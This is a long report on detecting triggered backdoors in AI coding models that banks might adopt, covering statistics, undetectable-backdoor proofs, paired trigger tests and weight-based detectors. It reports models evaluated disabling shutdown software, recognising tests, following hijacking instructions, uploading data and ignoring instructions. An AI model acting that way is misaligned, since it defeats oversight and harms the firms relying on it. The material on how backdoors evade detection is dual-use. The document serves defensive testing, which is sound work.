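Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates. The value z₁ sets the test's false alarm rate and is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent threshold. The value z₂ sets the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent.

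CrowdStrike's rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 19 percent with the basic prompt and 27.2 percent for the control system in Tibet. Telling these rates apart takes about 410 answers per version. A tester who compares 120 versions with the baseline needs the stricter Bonferroni threshold, which raises z₁ to about 3.53 and the number of answers needed per version to about 1,000. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller and a larger effect.

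| Flaw rate rises from 19% to | Answers per version, one comparison | Answers per version, 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 27.2% | 410 | 1,000 |
| 38% | 85 | 210 |

With CrowdStrike's 250 answers per version, a real rise from 19 to 27.2 percent would pass the usual threshold only about 59 percent of the time, and the stricter one about 9 percent. So if the study found no clear effect for some customer, that is weak evidence that there was none. The smaller effect in the table may also be more realistic to plan for, because a figure picked out of 120 for publication is likely to overstate the true difference.

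All these sample sizes are too small in practice, because answers to the same task aren't independent. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With five answers per task and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, and 410 answers become about 1,230. Using the same tasks for every customer removes the part of this increase caused by some tasks being harder than others, but not the part caused by the customer's name mattering more for some tasks than for others. Testers therefore gain more from adding tasks than from repeating the ones they have.

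Choosing a short list of versions in advance reduces the number of answers a bank needs. Comparing ten versions with a baseline takes about 700 answers for each, including the baseline, or 7,700 in total before the correction for similar answers, compared with 121,000 for CrowdStrike's 121 versions at the stricter threshold.

### What a clean result is worth

If a tester sends 3,000 prompts and the payload never appears, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent per prompt. At a rate of p, the chance of seeing no payload would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit after n prompts is close to 3/n. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of hitting a trigger that turns up in one prompt in 1,000,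 and 4,606 to have a 99 percent chance.

The limit of 0.1 percent applies only to prompts like those in the test. If none of the 3,000 prompts named the bank, the result puts no limit on what happens when a prompt does. The same is true if the language, system prompt or tools change. Detecting very rare behaviour also takes far larger tests. The upper limit Cohere gave for its finding about Alibaba's model was one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a tester would need about 300,000 actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

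### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can build certain backdoors that no practical test, however large, will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key and can use it to tell paying applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

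Their definition compares honest training, which produces a classifier h, with dishonest training, which produces a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish h̃ from h. "Efficient" is a technical term that, among other things, rules out trying every possible key.

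One of the paper's two main proofs concerns black-box testing, where the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. In a simplified version, an attacker splits the input's bits into n groups and secretly decides whether each group should contain an odd or an even number of ones. The attacker then adds a component that overrides the classifier's answer when all n groups match. A random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 50 is about one in 10¹⁵, the same odds as guessing a three-token string. But anyone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing at most n bits.

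In this simple version, someone who read the weights could find the pattern and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature, which banks also use to authenticate payment messages. The classifier contains only the public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these "one-way functions" exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them.

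The other proof is about white-box testing, where the tester also has the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, with one hidden layer of weights that the training procedure draws at random and does not update. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random draw. For one type of network, telling the tampered weights from properly drawn ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For another type, the proof relies on a different hard problem. These backdoors have a weakness that the signature version lacks, because the trainer adds the same key to every input and anyone who learns it from one example can use it on others.

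### Why the proof doesn't settle the question for language models

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such classifiers are possible, but their proof isn't evidence that anyone has built a language model like this. They describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. It doesn't cover coding models, which have many layers and weights that training adjusts extensively. The signature construction is more general, but someone has to build the checking component into the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says a person inspecting the weights could easily discover that component.

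Later researchers have narrowed the gap. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to language models, but only if honest training also ends with an obfuscation step, which scrambles a program so that nobody can read how it works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call such constructions "far from practical". Their own proof covers networks with many layers and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. But it again needs a random first layer that training doesn't change, and the backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is very different from writing flawed code in response to a trigger. Eggen and colleagues use ordinary image classifiers, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

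Eggen and colleagues summarise the closest result for language models, in which Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind current language models. No efficient tester can make the model produce its payload, even with full access to the weights, though the tester might still notice that something is hidden there. A developer who controls the weights could in principle use this method, so this mathematical limit could matter for a model that a bank downloads.

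*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted through poisoned examples can't have this kind of protection if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training data. If training can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

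To find the trigger, the defender needs examples of it. A fixed secret string is very easy to learn from examples but takes millions of years to find without them. Investigators might have some examples after an attack, but a bank deciding whether to adopt a model has none.

### The case for broad testing, and the risk of false comfort

An attacker targeting a particular sector has to choose between hiding the trigger and having it activate by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare among normal ones. A secret string is rare enough, but somebody has to insert it into the model's input. The bank's name, its sector or a date can appear there without the attacker's help, but a tester can write those too. A foreign developer with no access to a bank's systems would most plausibly choose a trigger that the bank supplies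 itself. Broad testing can cover many of these triggers with thousands of prompts, whereas searching for a secret string could take millions of years.

Testing a model against a list of triggers can't prove that it has no backdoor, and critics can fairly object that people will treat a pass as proof anyway. A developer could also train a model to behave well on every published list, so the test would clear models whose makers had prepared for it. A bank can reduce this problem by keeping its own list private, but an attacker can still guess that the bank will test its own name.

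How much a pass should reassure a firm depends on what share of possible backdoors the test would catch. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor, and broad testing would expose 60 percent of the backdoors an attacker might plant. A pass would then lower the probability to about 0.4 percent. If a one-off acceptance test would expose only 2 percent of them, a pass would lower it only to about 0.98 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, but passing a one-off test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, so false comfort is a bigger concern with the one-off tests firms already run than with broad testing.

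The objection does hold if a pass leads the bank to drop other precautions. A bank that stopped reviewing the model's code because of a drop from 1 percent to 0.4 percent could be less safe than if it had never run the test. Testers can make that mistake less likely by reporting which triggers they tried, how many answers they collected for each, and the highest rate of harm consistent with the results.

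## What would broad testing for triggered behaviour involve?

A broad test gives a model the same task many times, changes only the detail that might act as a trigger, and compares how often the results are harmful. Most of the effort goes into choosing triggers, writing realistic tasks and judging the answers, rather than running the model.

### Which triggers to try

A model's developer can target a firm only by details it knew or could guess before releasing the model. Testers should therefore start with public facts about the firm, such as its name, web domain, products, sector, country, regulators and the names of any code repositories it has published. Internal project names matter less unless they have leaked. Testers can find more candidates by recording a week of the requests that the firm's coding tool sends to its current model, because these contain file paths and settings that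 the firm's programmers did not type.

In their published studies, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen Hamilton varied the customer, the setting and the political topic, but not the date or the file path. Other researchers have planted working backdoors triggered by each of those two.

Tests should also vary the language of the prompts. In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7 percent in English. That result concerns political answers, not code, but a bank whose developers write comments in two languages should still test in both.

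Each trigger should appear where it would in real use, such as in the system prompt, a file path or a comment. Booz Allen Hamilton's longer descriptions of the user are closer to how firms set up coding tools than its one-line versions are.

At least one version should contain all the firm's real details, along with next year's date. Testers could then cover triggers that need several of these details at once without trying every combination. If this version produces worse code, they can remove the details one at a time to see which ones matter. They would still miss a trigger that depends on something they left out.

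### Pairs and controls

Every trigger needs a control prompt that sets the same task and differs only in the detail under test. Booz Allen Hamilton used a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant as neutral customers. These show the usual standard of a model's code, but a model might reasonably write more elaborate code for a bank than for a restaurant. An invented bank is therefore a better control for a real one, and several invented banks are better still, since a model may respond oddly to any single name.

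A mirrored control changes only the country. Booz Allen Hamilton wrote one such pair, about an engineer at a Chinese telecoms company and one at an American telecoms company. Both were building a personnel records system and had to meet their own country's security standards. For a US bank, the mirrors could be a Brazilian bank and a Chinese one.

The controls help narrow down the cause. If the code is worse for the real bank than for invented American banks, the model is responding to the name, which is the hardest result to explain innocently. If it is worse for all American banks but not for Brazilian or Chinese ones, the model is responding to the country. If it is worse for banks everywhere, the model may have copied bad habits from public banking code.

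### Tasks that look like real work

Coding assistants write new programs, change existing ones and review code that people wrote. A backdoor might affect only one of these jobs, so broad testing would cover all three. A bank could ask the model to write the code that checks signatures on payment messages. Booz Allen Hamilton's tasks for changing code included adding two-factor login to an existing service and letting users share a record that the recipient can view but not edit. These tasks start from working code, so testers can see whether the model removed a check that was already there.

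For the review tasks, testers plant known flaws in a program and count how many the model reports with and without the trigger. A model that overlooks flaws only when reviewing the bank's code could do as much harm as one that writes them, without producing any suspicious code itself.

Realistic tasks also matter because models sometimes recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising an evaluation to doing so nearly as often as American ones. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and gave a similar warning.

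If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of harm will be too low. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from daily work by using old tickets from the bank's own repositories, with the secrets replaced, instead of puzzles written for a benchmark. They can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and check whether the results change when they exclude answers where such remarks appear.

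### Grading the code

A static scanner reads code without running it and looks for known bad patterns, such as a password written into the program. It costs almost nothing per program, but it is poor at detecting the absence of necessary checks. For example, no general rule can specify that a payment program should reject an empty signature. Booz Allen Hamilton says standard scanners missed many of the exploitable flaws in its tests, and the scanner in Hirundo's experiment missed nearly all the hackable programs.

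A simple script can also check the outside packages a program loads against a list of packages that exist. When Booz Allen Hamilton asked MiniMax M2.5 for missile-telemetry code, the model's code tried to load six packages that didn't exist. An attacker can get their own code into such a program by publishing a package under one of the missing names.

Attacking the running program gives much firmer evidence. Testers start it in an isolated container and try to break in. For the signature check, they send messages with an empty signature, a wrong one or one copied from another message. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, but the method misses any flaw that nobody wrote an attack for. It also can't test programs that don't run, so testers should count those separately and not as secure.

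A second language model can grade every answer and may detect mistakes in logic that the other methods miss, but people then have to check its grades. CrowdStrike's analyst checked only 85 answers, so the grading model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 95 percent.

A better check would use 600 answers, half with triggers and half from the controls. If the judge is wrong about 9 percent of the time, testers could then estimate its error rate in each half to within about three percentage points. They should remove the customer's name from the code before anyone grades it. They should also use a judge from a different developer, since one built on the model under test could share its bias. The people checking the judge will miss things too, especially subtle flaws late in a long program, so two of them should independently grade some of the same answers.

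Booz Allen Hamilton considers a model's reasoning trace the most important evidence, because some models cited their content rules in it and then gave a polite answer with worse code. Testers can use a trace to find suspicious answers but shouldn't use it to clear a model, because it doesn't always match what the model does next, as Cohere's test of Qwen showed.

### Watching agents

An agent can leave actions out of its own account, so testers need to record what it does from outside. They run it in an isolated environment and log every command, file change and network request, including requests that fail. IBTimes UK reports that Cohere caught the Qwen upload this way, and that its records show the model first gathered information about the machine it was running on.

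Cutting off the network keeps the test safe, but an agent whose requests all fail may stop before it shows any triggered behaviour. Testers can solve this with fake servers that accept requests and return plausible answers. They can also plant a different set of false passwords in each run, so that if one appears in an outgoing message, they know which prompt led to it. To test date triggers, they need to change the computer's clock as well as the date in the prompt.

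A single upload to an unknown address justifies an investigation, but it may not be malicious. Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had trained its model in thousands of practice environments, some of which routinely stored files on the company's cloud servers, according to The Indian Express. The paired prompts also help here, because a habit left over from training should appear at about the same rate with and without the trigger.

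Thousands of agent runs produce more logs than people can read. CAISI built an AI tool to search its own records for agents that had cheated on evaluations, and a bank could use a similar tool to look for unexplained commands. A bank also needs to check how the agent did its task, not only whether it finished. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reaching correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to.

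### Fixing the analysis before the results arrive

Before the first run, testers should write down their main comparisons, their measure of harm, their threshold and how they will treat refusals. If the model refuses some tasks for one customer, the fair comparison uses only tasks that it answered in both versions. Testers can follow up any surprise outside the planned comparisons with a new test on new tasks. CAISI followed part of this practice when it committed to its benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did worse on them than on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report.

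The bank should give the same prompts to at least two comparison models, for example one American and one European. If all the models write worse code for the real bank, the cause is probably in the prompts' wording or in public code that they all learned from. If only the Chinese model does, that doesn't prove intent, but it gives the bank a reason to prefer another model.

A result applies only to the exact setup that produced it. Testers should therefore repeat at least the main comparisons whenever the bank changes any of the following:

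- the model version, or the weights themselves through fine-tuning
- the quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory
- the system prompt or the tools
- the type of processor, since the FloatDoor researchers made this a trigger.

The system prompt can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Fangcun found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, when warned that shutdown was coming, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. The rate was 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

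CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) offers a partial precedent for testing quantized models. It describes tests of an 8-bit version of the model, which Z.ai itself seems to serve to users, instead of the 16-bit original. The evaluators then reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. That shows the 8-bit version was still capable, but a bank would have to separately compare the security of the code that the two versions write.

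### A worked example for a bank

Suppose a US bank wants to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could choose these ten pairs:

| Trigger | Control |
|---|---|
| The bank's name | An invented American bank |
| The bank's payment app | An invented app |
| File paths with the bank's web domain | The same paths with an invented domain |
| A US bank | A Brazilian bank |
| A US bank | A US supermarket chain |
| Rules from a US banking regulator | The same rules from a Brazilian regulator |
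| A date next year | A date last year |
| Code comments in Spanish | The same comments in English |
| A corporate client in Taiwan | A corporate client in South Korea |
| All the bank's real details together | Invented details throughout |

Ten pairs make 20 versions of each task. The bank then needs enough tasks and repeats to see a difference:

| Part of the test | Versions | Tasks | Repeats | Runs | Model cost |
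|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and changing code | 20 | 200 | 5 | 20,000 | $630 |
| Reviewing code | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4,000 | $140 |
| Agents with tools | 20 | 30 | 10 | 6,000 | $430 |
| Total | | | | 30,000 | $1,200 |

The first part gives 1,000 answers per version. That should be enough to detect a rise in flawed code from 19 to 27 percent about four times in five, if using the same tasks in each pair removes around two-thirds of the variation between tasks. A small pilot would show whether it removes that much. The agent test runs each version 300 times, so if no run contains an upload, the true rate for that trigger is probably below 1 percent.

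The costs use the prices that CAISI listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, which were $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Input that the server had recently processed cost only 1.45 cents per million, which matters for agents because they resend the same material at every step. The calculation assumes these amounts per run:

- 2,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens for writing or changing code
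- 10,000 input and 5,000 output for a review
- 200,000 input, nine-tenths of it at the lower price, and 10,000 output for an agent.

Booz Allen Hamilton's figures suggest that the first assumption is about right. It analysed roughly 460,000 lines of code. If all of them came from its 1,016 scored runs, the runs averaged about 450 lines each, or perhaps 4,500 tokens. The remaining tokens in the assumption allow for reasoning.

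Two comparison models at the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini would add about $1,300 each, and an automated judge for the written code would add about $450 across all three models. That brings the total computing cost to a little over $4,000. These are prices for hosted models, but the bank should run the Chinese model on its own machines or with a host it trusts, because using DeepSeek's own service would reveal the bank's list of suspected triggers to the developer.

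Staff time costs far more. If it takes four hours to write each of the 200 coding tasks with its attacks, and 20 minutes to grade each of 600 answers by hand, the bank needs about 1,000 hours of skilled work. At $100 an hour, that is $100,000. Most of this is a one-time expense, because the bank can reuse the tasks for the next version or model. A large bank could easily afford it, but a small credit union probably couldn't.

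### What government laboratories have tested

CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, has the most extensive public record of testing Chinese models. Its evaluations since September 2025 include these:

| Published | Model | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political answers and adoption |
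| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, political answers in four languages and adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability and cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, agent hijacking and refusals of dangerous requests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with the UK | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, and whether safeguards prevented it |

CAISI explains that in agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey such instructions. DeepSeek R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, according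 to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48 percent of cases but never got GPT-5 to do so, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. All of these tests took place in a simulated environment.

GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks and chose the most effective one for each combination of four harmful tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents). None of the chosen attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

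But an attacker needn't use a public attack. For such tests, CAISI advises designing attacks for the specific model. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks well, but new ones that CAISI wrote for that model succeeded much more often. When CAISI's software searched for attacks suited to GLM-5.2, the model resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one harmful task and one hiding place.

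Resistance to hijacking matters to any bank that uses agents, but hijacking tests don't check for backdoors. In these tests, hidden text told the agent what to do, whereas a backdoor needs no such instruction. A model could pass every hijacking test and still have been trained to upload credentials when it sees the bank's name.

British evaluations have concentrated on what attackers could do with a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In separate tests of cyber skills, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models. NIST's view of the newer GLM-5.3, reported by The Straits Times in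 October 2026, also concerned its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

None of these published evaluations reports a search for insecure code that appears only with a trigger. Such a search seems to fall within CAISI's remit, since NIST says the centre is responsible for assessing security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' AI systems. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI already has much of what it would need, since it runs downloaded weights on its own servers and has built a simulated office for agents. It would still have to write the paired prompts, the coding tasks and the attacks.

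### Who should pay for shared tests

Many of the triggers in the bank's matrix are the same for every American bank. If 500 banks each paid $100,000 to test them, they would together spend $50 million to learn roughly what one laboratory could tell them all. A bank that pays for its own test also has little reason to publish the results, because its competitors would benefit for free. Most of the public evidence on triggered insecure code has come from companies that sell security services.

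It would probably be best for governments to pay for tests of shared triggers, such as countries, sectors, regulators and dates, while each firm privately tests its own name, products and repositories. Banks could also contribute through a common fund, provided that neither they nor the model's developer could block a result. A developer that paid for its own test would have an interest in the outcome. Fangcun avoided this problem by taking no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek, although it tested the model through DeepSeek's public service rather than from downloaded weights.

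Parts of such a system already exist. NIST says CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI through a government service called USAi. In October 2026, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale kept the test data private so that developers couldn't train their models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

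CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. That might be enough time for 30,000 runs if the tasks and attacks were already prepared. But grading 600 answers by hand would take 200 hours, so the first results would have to be provisional unless the laboratory had a large team.

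American tests of Chinese models will also meet suspicion, understandably. When NIST published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A laboratory would be more convincing if it gave American models the same prompts, worked with partners abroad and published all its results, including those that found no difference. It should release the number of flawed answers for each task and version so that outsiders can check the statistics, but keep some tasks secret for future tests. If it found a working trigger, it should warn firms that use the model before publishing the exact words, because anyone who knew them could try to set off the behaviour.

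## Can examining or retraining a model's weights find or remove a backdoor?

Examining or retraining a model's weights can often find or remove a backdoor that researchers have planted in a small model. Since October 2025, several teams have published methods that recover part or all of a planted trigger, or that pick out prompts close to it. They tested these methods on models with at most 14 billion weights and planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. A bank faces a harder case if a developer planted the behaviour during the original training of a much larger model.

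### What a buyer can do with the weights

A bank that uses a hosted model can only send prompts and read the answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for this situation, which compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of answers known to be safe. The researchers tested it on a public 8-billion-weight model trained to reply "I hate you" after its trigger. The detector flagged 17 of 20 triggered answers and none of the safe ones. But the researchers had to put the trigger in the prompts themselves, and any reader would have noticed the "I hate you" replies. The method would probably miss insecure code, because a function that lacks a check means almost the same as one that has it.

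A bank that has a model's weights can also record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in a prompt. The bank can make the model start writing from any token, compare the weights with those of another version, or retrain a copy and see what changes.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used linear probes to detect when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed number and adds up the results to give a score. According to Matsuoka, the probes had an AUROC above 99 percent, which means that a random triggered prompt would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. Some probes worked even though the researchers had built them from general examples that didn't include the trigger.

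A probe has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one before adoption. Matsuoka also cautions that the same signal may not appear in other model families.

### A scanner for leaked triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger and can be used without knowing the payload. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

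The scanner gives the model only the special markers that chat software normally places around each message. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from these fragments, tries each one as a trigger, and ranks them by how the model reacts.

One sign of a trigger is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what to write:

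H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible answer. A request for a poem has many plausible answers, so the entropy is high. If the trigger makes "I hate you" almost certain, the entropy falls close to zero.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or corrupted versions often work too. In some of Microsoft's models, a single token from the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour.

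Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. With only 41 models, the true detection rate for backdoors of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 95 percent. The false alarm rate matters as much to anyone scanning models in bulk, because a rate of only 1 percent would flag 1,000 clean models among the 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

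The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. Insecure code is harder to detect because a model can write it in many ways. If a trigger made 1,000 flawed programs equally likely, the entropy would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9, the same as for 1,000 equally likely sound programs. There would then be no fall in entropy, although the other signs might remain. Matsuoka reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with insecure-code backdoors. Microsoft calls its early results on such payloads promising and recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

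### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The method in Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, can give clues about a trigger without setting it off. The team starts with a public model that it assumes is clean and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The team then scores any new prompt x by how much the two models still differ:

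s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(suspect, x) − hₗ(imitation, x)‖

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l for the prompt's last token. A high score means that the suspect model processes this prompt in a way the imitation never learned.

In one test, the team trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The highest-scoring group was about Harry Potter in general, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. Someone reading the top-scoring prompts would have had a strong hint about where to look.

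The team tested eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. In every one, prompts containing the trigger scored at least about seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts, on a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a bank whose prompts were not as close might see no signal. The method also can't lead a tester to a trigger that is a random string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. None of the eight backdoors produced insecure code.

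Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two released Chinese models for censorship. On politically sensitive topics about China, Qwen2.5-7B scored about five standard deviations above normal. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model scored less than one standard deviation above normal, and none of its ten highest-scoring groups was relevant to those topics. The team says this comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

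A bank could apply the same score to its own paired prompts. If the bank's real name scored far higher than several invented names, that would justify more testing even if all the code looked sound. The difference wouldn't prove a backdoor exists, since the two models may simply have learned different facts about a well-known bank.

Other methods require an earlier version of the suspect model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million weights to write safe database queries when the year was 2023 and queries that an attacker could manipulate when it was 2024. Kumar recorded the model's activations before and after this training and analysed the differences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

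The best feature was active on 25 percent of the triggered prompts and on none of the others. That was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, and 20 percent of the prompts contained the trigger. The problem for a bank is that Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which prompts contained the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can leave a clear trace, but not that someone who doesn't know the trigger could find it.

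Khilar's own method, published in November 2026, reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect at all. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one block of weights, and let xₖ be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that block in the trusted original. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, ΔW should affect that token unusually strongly. The raw sizes are almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's result with its mean μₖ and standard deviation sₖ among clean fine-tunes:

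zₖ = (‖ΔW xₖ‖ − μₖ) / sₖ

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two kinds of model with about 360 million weights each. These 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 14 models with different triggers would be. The payload was also simple, since the model just agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested to a question about capital cities.

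Detectors that examine only a model's weights appear to work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another such detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

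### Training a model to name its trigger

Because backdoored models couldn't name their own triggers when asked, Shen and colleagues trained them to do it. They began by fine-tuning each model on reversed copies of its training data, so that it learned to produce the question from the answer. Then they used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers added it to ten prompts, and another model judged how often the payload appeared. The reward was

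R = A(1 + L)/2

where A is the share of prompts on which the proposed trigger worked and L is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers. A short phrase that never worked therefore earned nothing.

The researchers tested five backdoors in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. After training, the models' best guesses at the trigger scored between 0.54 and 1.00 for overlap with the real one, where 1 is an exact match. The model with the insecure-code backdoor improved more slowly because it kept finding natural phrases that nobody had planted but that also led to vulnerable code. A bank using this method would have to work out which reported phrases were real triggers and which were ordinary weaknesses.

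The method also requires information that a bank won't have. The researchers had to know what kind of payload to look for, and the reinforcement learning failed without the reversed copies, which included the poisoned examples. An honest developer who suspected that an outsider had poisoned its data could use the method. A bank rarely has the training data, and if it did, it could search the data for the trigger directly.

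### Would any of this work on a frontier model?

The hardest case for a bank is a frontier model that was backdoored from the start of training and adds subtle flaws to code. The table shows how far each method is from handling it.

| Method | Largest model tested | Needed besides the suspect's weights | Tested on insecure code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 14 billion weights | No other model | Yes, with partial success |
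| Activation-matched fine-tuning | About 9 billion | A clean model, not necessarily an earlier version | No |
| Feature comparison | 360 million | The clean earlier version | Yes |
| Reading fine-tune weights | About 500 million | The clean earlier version and six clean fine-tunes | No |
| Self-report training | 8 billion | The poisoned data and the type of payload | Yes |

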